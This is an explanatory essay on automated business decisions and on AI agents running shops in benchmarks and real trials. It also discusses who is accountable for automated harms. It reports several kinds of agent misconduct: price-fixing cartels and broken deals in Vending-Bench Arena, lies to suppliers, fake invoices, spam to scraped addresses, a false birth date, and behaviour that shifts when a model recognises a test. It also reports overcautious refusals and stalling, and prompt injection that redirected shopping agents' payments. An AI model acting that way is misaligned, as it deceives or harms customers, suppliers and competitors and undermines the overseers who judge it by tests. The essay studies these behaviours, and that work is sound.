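Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 began with a mistake inside the firm. Its software split each customer's order into smaller ones to send to the market. For an order of 1,000 shares, it might send ten orders for 100 and then stop. Feldman explains in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* that a technician installing new code missed one of the eight servers. The old code on that server could no longer stop when it had filled a customer's order.

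The SEC found that 212 small customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and identified an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, although the SEC says they were a chance to find and fix the problem.

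Knight's staff had full authority to stop the software, but didn't understand what was happening. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old code there too. According to Finance Magnates, the SEC's charges included inadequate procedures for testing software and for guiding employees through a major incident. The account that received the shares also wasn't linked to automatic limits on the firm's total exposure. Such a limit could have stopped the trading without anyone diagnosing the fault. Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

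The two failures show how quickly automated trading can move money. They provide little evidence about software choosing investments, because a person decided that the fund should sell in 2010, and customers chose the original 212 trades in 2012.

### Trading programs that learn

Central banks are now more concerned about programs that develop their own strategies. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and sell at the same time in a crisis. It also said a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. In a speech that February, Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve similarly warned that AI agents might converge on strategies that manipulate the market. In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised regulators,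 including the Bank, for waiting to see what happens, and called for AI-specific stress tests, which simulate how firms would cope with a crisis.

These were warnings about what could happen, and some research by central bank economists suggests otherwise. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee had language models play a trading game previously used to study herding among people. The models relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less than people did. But traders in the game receive different private information. If a thousand funds ask the same model to interpret the same news, they could all sell together without copying one another.

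Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulated traders learned to earn high profits without communicating, and such behavior could also make share prices less accurate. Suppose several programs know that a share trading at $100 is really worth $110. If they compete, they buy quickly and the price soon approaches $110. They can all keep buying cheaply if each buys only a little at a time, but the price then stays wrong for longer, making it a poorer guide for other investors to where their money would do most good. No one has yet shown that trading programs do this in a real market, where investigators would have to distinguish it from ordinary caution about moving the price.

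### When many firms use the same model

If several lenders use the same software, someone it wrongly rejects may be refused by all of them. Suppose loan officers at three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. Of 10,000 creditworthy people who apply to all three, about ten get no loan. If the lenders all switch to the same program, which wrongly refuses 5%, each makes half as many of these mistakes, but 500 people get no loan.

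In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show that a shared model can even make the firms worse off. In a simplified version of their argument, two firms each hire one person, and one applicant is worth $100 more than any other. The firms choose in random order. Each firm's own recruiters identify the best applicant 60% of the time, independently of the other firm's. A program that both firms can buy identifies her 80% of the time, but when it misses her, it misses her for both firms. The table shows a firm's average gain.

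| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | $42 | $36 |
| Firm uses the program | $56 | $40 |

Each firm does better with the program whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and each gains $40. Each would have gained $42 if both had kept their less accurate recruiters, because one firm would often have noticed an applicant the other had missed. If the program recognised the best applicant more than 84% of the time, both firms would gain more with it than with their recruiters.

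American mortgages come close to this arrangement, since so many lenders rely on two companies' underwriting software. But independent judgement would probably help less than in these examples, because lenders with separate software still read the same credit reports and make some of the same mistakes. The mortgage studies above don't measure the harm, because they don't follow creditworthy applicants from lender to lender. The nearest direct evidence comes from other tasks. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial systems that classify images, speech and text, and found that more people were misclassified by every system than chance would predict. Those systems came from different companies, so buying from separate suppliers may not solve the problem.

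A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that outside suppliers provided a third of British financial firms' AI uses, and that the three most common suppliers of models made up 44% of those named. This concentration is high enough to take the Bank's warning seriously, but it doesn't show that the firms trade alike. The Australian batteries remain the clearest case of shared software affecting a real market.

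Stock ordering could become concentrated too, though it hasn't yet. Distribution Strategy Group's *Amazon Expands AI Supply Chain Push with Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business now sells other firms AI agents that monitor their supply chains and recommend what to do. If many distributors relied on these agents, one bad forecast could leave them all short of the same product, and Amazon, which competes with some of them, would influence what they stock.

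### People adapt to what the system rewards

Drivers, borrowers and suppliers change their behaviour once they know, or think they know, what the software favours, so a system can influence them in ways nobody designed. A driver in one of Binns and colleagues' workshops described refusing two trips, hearing nothing for a while and deciding he had better accept the next one "whether it suits me or not". Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber in France until 2019, claims in Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* that drivers who refused too many trips got fewer offers.

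In the British data, drivers whose hourly pay held up tended to accept slightly more trips. The software might reward drivers for accepting, or drivers who get better offers might refuse fewer of them. But a driver who believes that refusing trips will bring him less work is less free to refuse, even if he is wrong. An experiment that randomly varied acceptance rates among similar drivers would help show whether the software rewards acceptance, and Uber is in the best position to run it.

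Many of Amazon's suppliers preferred to sell directly to shoppers through its marketplace, where they controlled their own prices and product descriptions. Others hired people who knew how to sell on the site. Kwon, a former Amazon vendor manager, started a company that advises fashion and beauty brands. The software thus moved some of the negotiating from Amazon to outside specialists. Small suppliers that can't afford such advice may lose out, though neither account of Amazon measures this.

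Some people adapt by deceiving the system. American credit-repair firms used to sell customers a place on a stranger's well-managed credit card account, which could raise their credit score without making them more likely to repay. FICO changed its scoring formula to counter this. In markets, the trader Navinder Sarao placed large orders he intended to cancel, to make other traders and their programs react. He pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing, in 2016. American prosecutors say it contributed to the flash crash, though how much is disputed. Firms have reason to keep their formulas secret from people who would manipulate them, but this secrecy also keeps honest drivers from knowing how the formulas work.

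### Losing the people who could decide without it

An override is useful only as long as somebody knows what the right decision would be. When Amazon's software once forecast demand for white socks badly, Ralf Herbrich, who ran its machine-learning team, was incredulous, because white socks ought to be easy to forecast. His team found that misspellings and variant names had given Amazon 58,000 colour categories, according to TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers*. Standardising the colours fixed the forecast. Herbrich could catch the error because he knew roughly what the forecast should be. For a new gadget with an odd sales pattern, a buyer who has spent years with similar products is more likely to have that knowledge.

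Many of those buyers have moved to other jobs. According to an account on Amazon's website, Hands off the Wheel was meant to reassign people, not to eliminate their jobs. Reassignment is better for the employees than dismissal, but a buyer who now develops a new service no longer practises ordering toys for Christmas. Amazon would find it hard to go back to manual ordering for 20 million products, even if its managers had the formal right to do so. But it has scientists who can inspect and repair the forecasts, and they may be more useful than a large team of buyers for a fault like the colour categories.

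Knight Capital also lost knowledge of its systems, though it still employed people to run them. Nobody realised that old code left on its servers could start trading again. A firm that keeps a technical staff can still lose the ability to control its software if the people who understood the older parts leave or forget.

None of these cases shows whether people become worse at a decision after software takes it over. The best recent measurement comes from medicine, where Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, and the patients or workload could have changed over the same months, but the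 drop is large enough to worry about.

Businesses could run a similar check more cheaply. A retailer could have its buyers order a random 1% of products without seeing the forecast, and a bank could have loan officers judge a sample of applications before they see the score. If the results got worse each year, the firm would know that its staff were losing the ability to take over. These exercises would also slow the loss, though the firm would have to accept some worse orders and loans.

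## AI agents that run businesses and buy for customers

Software that orders stock, dispatches drivers or approves loans handles one kind of decision each. A few experimenters have put an AI agent in charge of a whole business, usually a very small one. Most of these experiments come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI models and operates a platform for autonomous companies. It knows the subject unusually well, but it also has a commercial interest in it.

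### What an agent needs to run a business

A language model only produces text. To have it run a shop, developers write a program that sends the model its latest messages, carries out the action the model writes in reply and reports the result. If a supplier offers cola at $1.50 a bottle, the model might write an email ordering 200 bottles. The program sends the email, and a later message reports that the cola has arrived. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated year of running a vending machine, takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

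The developers state the goal in the model's instructions. In Vending-Bench 2, they tell the model to maximise profit and warn it that "you will be judged solely on your bank account balance" after a year.

Memory is harder to provide, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of the business gets too long, the program condenses it, and the agent has to rely on the summary and its own notes. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, earned less when set to reason at maximum length than at the next level down. It wrote about five times as much reasoning at the maximum setting, so the program had to condense its record more than twice as often, and Andon Labs suspects that it lost more information as a result. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times in each run.

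An agent that runs a real business needs ways to pay and get paid. In a recent trial, Andon Labs gave each agent an American bank account, a debit card, a service for taking card payments, web hosting, a browser and an email address (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The agents could also start sub-agents, which are further copies of a model that each do part of the job, such as writing the website.

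People still do whatever the agent can't or isn't allowed to do, such as loading a physical vending machine or signing the lease on a physical shop. In the trial that Faisal describes, the agents were supposed to manage without human help, but one model would not agree to websites' terms of service for its businesses and asked 21 times for a person to step in. The people an agent depends on have some control, since they can stop the business by declining to act. In all these experiments, a human-owned company also owned the business.

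### A simulated year with a vending machine

In Vending-Bench 2, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its machine. It looks for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had earned just over $8,000. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it with $16,484, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), so the best score roughly doubled in nine months. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, nearly four times Gemini's score, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks. Nobody has earned $63,000 in the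 simulation, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The balances also leave out the cost of running the model. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts this cost at $810 for Astra's year and $104 for GPT-6 Sol's. Sol's average balance was $14,428, about $1,090 less than Astra's. Subtracting the running costs reduces that gap to about $380.

Recognising a test can also hurt a model's performance. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth with $9,628, identified the benchmark and recalled from a paper about it that every product had a reference price and a set sensitivity to price changes. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model treated the bankruptcy as a possible trap. It ordered quantities too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the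 low score.

One weakness of the simulation is that a language model plays the suppliers and may accept promises that a real wholesaler would ignore. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) make this criticism in *CEO-BENCH* and avoid the problem by having explicit rules determine almost everything that happens. Their agent runs a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with business customers. It can't see what its 26 customer groups want or how satisfied they are, and it may not lose customers over a mistake until weeks later.

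Many of the models went bankrupt. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than the original $1 million, and they didn't do so consistently. Opus 4.8 attracted more customers than Fable 5 at first, then lost all of them halfway through.

Every model also earned less than a program that followed fixed rules without a language model. The people who wrote those rules had presumably built the simulated market too, an advantage no real manager has. Newer models may well beat the rules. But a firm choosing between an agent and simple software would need to test both, because an agent that can write forecasting code and negotiate contracts may still run the company worse than simple software would.

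### Price agreements between agents

Vending-Bench Arena puts several AI agents' vending machines at the same location. The agents can email, trade with and pay one another, but Andon Labs scores each agent on its own balance. Simulated customers almost always choose the cheapest drink.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Each agent knew that its rivals were AI systems but saw them only under human pseudonyms, according to TechFeed. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

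That one cent is worth a lot when customers buy from the cheapest machine. If customers want 300 bottles a week and all three machines charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and earns $65. If one charges $2.14, it can sell all 300 and earn $192 until the others respond. Sol ended the game with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) instead puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, but that is its average from running a machine alone.

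The pricing agents in laboratory studies kept prices high without communicating, but the agents in the arena proposed prices to each other in writing, which would be illegal for two competing shopkeepers. In one game, Opus 4.8 accepted such a proposal, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and threatened a price war if rivals undercut the agreed price.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only model to start a cartel in five arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 refused every invitation. In other Andon Labs simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

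The instructions give the agents a strong reason to collude, because only their final balance counts. Opus 4.8 also reasoned that the simulation allowed messages between competitors and had no rule against coordinating prices. A manager judged only by profit might reason similarly, although she would have to consider the law.

Andon Labs found that the models often recognized that they were in a simulation and used this to excuse their behaviour. Forming a cartel in a simulation may not show that a model would form one in business, just as forming one in a board game doesn't show that a person would. However, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered proposing it under the name of "market stabilization". Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about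 thirty times and rejected it every time. Awareness of the simulation doesn't explain the difference between the two models unless Opus 5.5 took the simulation for reality, which seems unlikely.

Knowing it is being tested can also make a model behave better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), reports that Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1. These were quick experiments on one unusual task, but they suggest that a model may behave worse if it thinks nobody can get hurt, and better if it thinks somebody is grading its conduct. A model in an arena game could hold both beliefs, so it might behave either better or worse in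 a real market.

Opus 5.5 behaved less ethically toward suppliers than toward competitors. In one solo run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and had failed to get its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. It then told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the text the model could read, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the figure.

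### Real shops and real customers

In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic tested an agent on real customers in Project Vend, in which a version of Claude named Claudius ran a small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic chose a shop as a simple test of whether AI can manage and acquire economic resources. It later reported that in the first phase Claudius lost money, once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

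For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and better software for tracking stock and customers. It also made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and weeks with a loss became rare. Another agent, appointed as chief executive to impose financial discipline, helped much less. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. This is a small example of a problem Catalini and colleagues warn about, that using one AI to check another can create false confidence.

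Andon Labs had similar trouble with its own vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concludes that none of the agents running them had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. The agents handled small tasks well but planned poorly and often put pleasing customers ahead of making money.

In 2026 Andon Labs gave AI agents their own premises, including a San Francisco shop called Andon Market and a café in Stockholm. It signed the café's lease and gave an agent named Mona a budget and full authority over operations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers roughly the café's first two weeks. A new café can be busy for two weeks and still lose money over a year, especially if some customers come because they are curious about the AI manager.

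Other experimenters have given agents less supervision, with worse results. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol run an existing phone app for 24 hours. The app gained five users and no revenue. The agent's cash fell from $350 to $250.50, and Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447.

In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8, a Chinese model, sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. These messages went to real people, so the lack of anyone to harm can't explain all the misconduct in Andon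 Labs' simulations.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The largest trial with real money is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, which began on 30 November 2026. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The models had to think of a product, build a website and find customers. The rules banned unsolicited messages, required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours, and excluded anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money.

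| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra won by doing very little. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising and applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away willing customers. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs said Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy, but thought this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. Over these 77 hours, though, the calculation was correct, because a business that spent nothing would have done better than all 15.

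Fable's businesses sold energy-code reports to builders and same-day funeral programmes, among other things. The funeral business made two sales worth $338 but lost $503, half of Fable's total loss. All the sales came through Google advertisements. Faisal reports that 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

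That implies about 650 clicks. If 4% of those clicks had led to a purchase at Fable's average price of $63, the five businesses would have taken in about $1,640. They spent about $1,710, so they would have come close to breaking even if the extra orders cost almost nothing to fulfil. With only 11 sales, the true purchase rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 3%, but even 3% is below the usual figure.

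These losses exclude the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents used about $2,800 of computing in 72 hours, or $400 each, and spent only $360 in total on everything else. If computing cost as much per business in MMM-Bench, the total loss would be about $8,700, rather than the reported $2,742.

Trials like these show that an agent can open a business, take payments and serve a few strangers with little help. They also show how models act when a rule is inconvenient. Neon twice entered a made-up date of birth on a sign-up form, while Fable refused to.

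They are much weaker evidence of whether an agent could run a profitable firm. Few human founders would expect a profit after three days, and no people were given the same $1,000 and rules for comparison. In that time, a business pays for advertising but gains little from reputation or returning customers. With five businesses per model, one unlucky choice can also change the ranking. A better trial would last at least a year, count computing costs and include people with the same budget. The café and Andon Market may show how an agent does over a longer period, but each is a single business that attracts attention because an AI runs it.

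### Who decides when an agent dismisses a worker

When Andon Market first dismissed a worker, people reviewed the dismissal and carried it out. They had formal authority, because the worker would have kept the job if they had refused. Whether they also had real authority depends on what they knew and how much time they had.

Suppose an agent recommends dismissing a shop assistant for arriving late six times. If the reviewers read only the agent's summary, they can judge whether six late arrivals justify dismissal, but not whether she was late six times. The agent has effectively decided the case by choosing what to record. If the reviewers also look at the door records and talk to the assistant, they may learn that the agent changed the rota without telling her, which would be a good reason to reject the recommendation.

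The first dismissal by a well-known experimental shop is also likely to get more attention than later ones, especially if one reviewer had to cover 500 such shops by the time those happened.

An agent that controls the rota could push a worker out by cutting her hours from 30 a week to four, without producing a dismissal for anyone to review. A firm that wants people to decide who keeps a job would therefore have to review large cuts in hours as well. Having people carry out these decisions is a further safeguard, because someone who has to tell a worker she has lost her job may ask why. That check is missing when a program cancels her access card.

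### What AI agents buy

Shops run by AI agents still need customers, who can refuse to buy from them. But customers may soon hand over that decision too, by asking an agent to find and pay for a product.

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and sent language models to buy ordinary products there. They randomly changed each product's position on the page, price, rating and labels, so if an agent buys the same stapler more often when it appears in the top row, the position must be the cause.

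In one study of AI shopping agents, a product's position on the page strongly affected whether the agents bought it, but the effect differed between models, so no position was best for every agent. The agents were less likely to buy products labelled as sponsored and more likely to buy those the platform endorsed. Avoiding sponsored products may help shoppers, but favoring endorsed ones lets the platform steer purchases, because it chooses which products to endorse.

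The agents also concentrated their purchases on a few products and ignored others completely. The products they favoured changed when a developer updated the model, so a seller could lose much of its market overnight even though customers' preferences had not changed. A seller's agent sometimes gained a considerable share of sales by making small changes to a product description to suit what shoppers were asking for.

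Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, which Bansal, Hua and colleagues described in 2025, simulates a market in which agents act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent might search for a restaurant that serves certain dishes and has outdoor seating, then contact businesses, compare their offers and pay. The researchers measured how much the customer valued the result, minus the price.

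The best models came close to the ideal result when the search gave them the most suitable businesses. They did worse with realistic searches, and more search results didn't help. All the models tended to take the first acceptable offer, which made a quick reply ten to thirty times as valuable to a business as a better offer. When a business hid instructions to the customer's agent in its messages, GPT-4o and two smaller models sent it all their payments, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 resisted.

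Those models are now old, and Allouah and colleagues found that newer versions made fewer mistakes when one product was clearly best. The vending-machine simulations are more recent, and their agents also have to buy from suppliers. Newer models aren't reliably better at this. Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent suppliers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. A shopper whose agent updates automatically could get a worse buyer without noticing.

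### When an agent chooses for the customer

Consumers influence what firms make because their purchases show what they want. Suppose that of 1,000 people buying a kettle, 600 want the cheapest one and 400 would pay more for one that lasts. If they choose for themselves, manufacturers see demand for both. If they all ask the same AI agent for "a good kettle" and it picks the cheap one 95% of the time, sales of the durable kettle fall from 400 to 50. Its manufacturer may stop making it, even though 400 people would still prefer it.

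An AI shopping agent could give consumers more influence over manufacturers. Few people have time to read the repair records of thirty kettles, but an agent could read them in seconds. If many buyers told it they wanted a kettle to last ten years, it might serve them better than their own search, and manufacturers would have more reason to build durable kettles. The outcome depends on whether the agent learns what each person wants or fills in the gaps with its own preferences. People seldom state everything they care about, and they often discover what they want while looking.

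Who makes the final choice matters here, as it did for the milk order. A shopper who asks for three suggestions and picks one keeps some control, though the agent has already excluded everything else. A shopper who approves a weekly basket of 60 items at a glance is in much the same position as the manager who accepted 3,000 orders at once. If the agent buys without asking, the shopper can still set a budget, rule out brands or switch to another agent. The threat of switching is useful only if she can tell that her agent chooses badly, which is hard if she never sees the alternatives.

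The company that trained the agent then has some of the influence that shoppers had. It may not want that influence or know what the model will choose, since a preference for one kettle can arise without anyone programming it. The bias towards quick offers would also change how firms behave. If agents choose a plumber who answers within a second over a better one who takes an hour, plumbers have to automate their replies to stay in business, even though their customers would gladly have waited.

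Refunds matter more when agents choose what to buy, because returning a product may be the first decision the customer makes herself. Sellers can learn from returns that a purchase was wrong, even when an agent made it. MMM-Bench required its businesses to make refunds easy. Andon Labs left refunds to the agents in its vending simulation, and Opus 5.5 refused some requests while Grok 4.7 refused most.

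## Who answers for an automated decision

Someone who loses a job or a loan because of software needs a person who will reconsider the decision, or a firm that will pay for the harm. She can't reverse the decision herself, as a shopper can by returning a kettle that her software agent chose badly.

Suppose Nadia applies for a job at a retailer just after midnight and gets a rejection email 40 minutes later. The retailer rents its screening software from a supplier, which trained it on past hiring decisions. The software ranked Nadia low because of a two-year gap in her employment, when she was having treatment for cancer. Her rejection raises three questions:

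- Who caused it? The supplier trained the software, earlier managers made the decisions it learned from, and a recruiter set it to reject the lowest-ranked 80% of applicants.
- Who has to pay? It could be the retailer, the supplier or both, and a court can order a firm to pay even if nobody there deserves blame.
- Who can explain the rejection and reverse it? The supplier's engineers may understand the ranking best, but only the retailer can offer Nadia an interview.

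Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. If the retailer paid Nadia $5,000 without finding out why she ranked low, it would keep rejecting people like her. An accountability gap arises when no person is, or feels, answerable for a harm like this.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn would cause harms that nobody could fairly be blamed for. The argument starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. This principle works well for ordinary products. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, the person who lit it is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

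Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody in the building told the lift to do that. The manufacturer built it to learn by trial and error, so it was bound to make some errors, but the manufacturer couldn't have predicted this one. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible, and that such cases will multiply because society won't give up machines this useful.

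One reply is that somebody chose to install the lift. The retailer that rejected Nadia likewise chose to have software screen applicants. It couldn't have predicted her rejection, but it could have tested how often the software makes such mistakes. If a test shows that the software wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants, and 2,000 qualified people apply each year, the retailer can expect to turn away about 100 of them. It could have picked a different cut-off or had people read the applications.

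Matthias rejects statistics as an answer, because knowing how often a machine fails doesn't prevent any particular failure. But people are often responsible for a risk without knowing whom it will hurt. A driver who speeds past a school is responsible for the danger even though he can't predict which child will step into the road.

The reply is weaker when the risk was reasonable. If the retailer tested the software carefully and found that it made fewer mistakes than its recruiters, it is hard to say that anyone did wrong. Nadia still lost the job, so part of Matthias's gap remains, but it is smaller than the paper suggests because Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Employers already pay for many mistakes their staff make at work, including ones no employer could have foreseen. The law can treat software the same way, so Nadia could be compensated even if no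 one is to blame.

Matthias also considers having a person check every decision. His example is a cancer-diagnosis program for rural areas with no senior pathologist, where requiring a human check would defeat the program's purpose. The example doesn't carry over well to hiring, because the retailer has recruiters who could read Nadia's application and uses software to save the cost of their time. Matthias counts supervision as impossible if it is too expensive, but a firm that skips the check to save money has chosen to do so and can answer for that choice.

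### Blaming the nearest person

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, though, protects the system's reputation by taking the blame.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room directly showed how much was left, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Early news coverage blamed human error. But other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had not shut down the reactor.

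Elish's article opens with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators had found that she was looking at her phone, so she was at least partly to blame. But Uber had decided to rely on one person to stay alert for hours in a car that mostly drove itself.

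Elish's evidence is a few famous accidents and how people explained them, so it doesn't show how often operators take too much of the blame. The operators at Three Mile Island did make serious mistakes, and official investigators also criticised the plant's management and design. Still, the same pattern could happen in an office. If a recruiter had clicked "confirm" on Nadia's rejection, the retailer could have disciplined him and left the software as it was.

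This complicates the advice from Wiles and colleagues that firms name an accountable person for each AI agent. Naming someone helps if that person can inspect the agent's work, change its settings and stop it. If the person lacks those powers, the firm has mainly chosen in advance whom to blame. In their study of managers reviewing an AI's documents, some managers blamed the AI instead, which is no better because it also spares the people who set the targets and the budget for checking.

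### The firm that uses the software

A firm generally can't escape liability by saying that its software made the decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal heard a claim from Jake Moffatt, who had booked flights to Toronto and back after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot had told Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the chatbot's answer linked to a page stating that the airline didn't accept such requests after the trip. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused a refund.

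Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for its chatbot's statements. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

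The Air Canada ruling is a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, though news reports often treat it as a landmark. The tribunal found Air Canada liable because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so an airline that could show thorough testing might have had a better defence. California went further in rejecting the argument that an AI system is responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, defendants there who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

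Nadia's case is harder than Moffatt's. Moffatt relied on a false statement and could show what it cost. Nadia can't easily show that she would have got the job, and in the United States it is usually legal to reject a qualified applicant by mistake. She needs to show that the rejection broke a specific law, such as the ban on disability discrimination. Many people wrongly rejected by software therefore have no claim against anyone, even when it is clear who made the decision.

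### The supplier of the software

The main American case about suppliers began when Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening tools and got none of them. One of the jobs was very similar to the contract work he was already doing at Hewlett Packard. He applied for another at 12:55 am and was rejected less than an hour later.

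In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that it only sold software and so wasn't covered by laws on employers. The federal district court in San Francisco let the case proceed. American discrimination law counts an employer's "agent" as an employer, and the court reasoned that a supplier can be an agent if employers delegate to it a traditional function, such as rejecting applicants. According to the complaint, Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than only applying criteria that employers had written.

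To test Workday's position, the judge described a supplier that secretly designs its software to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know, so they haven't discriminated intentionally. If the law doesn't cover the supplier, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. The judge called this "the very gap" that liability for agents should close. The employers in this example could still be liable for disparate impact, meaning a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without enough justification, because that doesn't require intent. Mobley's surviving claims are of this kind.

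The facts that helped Mobley at this early stage are weak evidence of discrimination. If a qualified applicant has a 2% chance of passing each employer's first screen, and the results are independent, about 13% of such applicants would fail 100 times in a row. If the chance is 5%, fewer than 1% would. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests software sent it, but the reason could be a missing qualification. Mobley will need data on how the software treated thousands of applicants.

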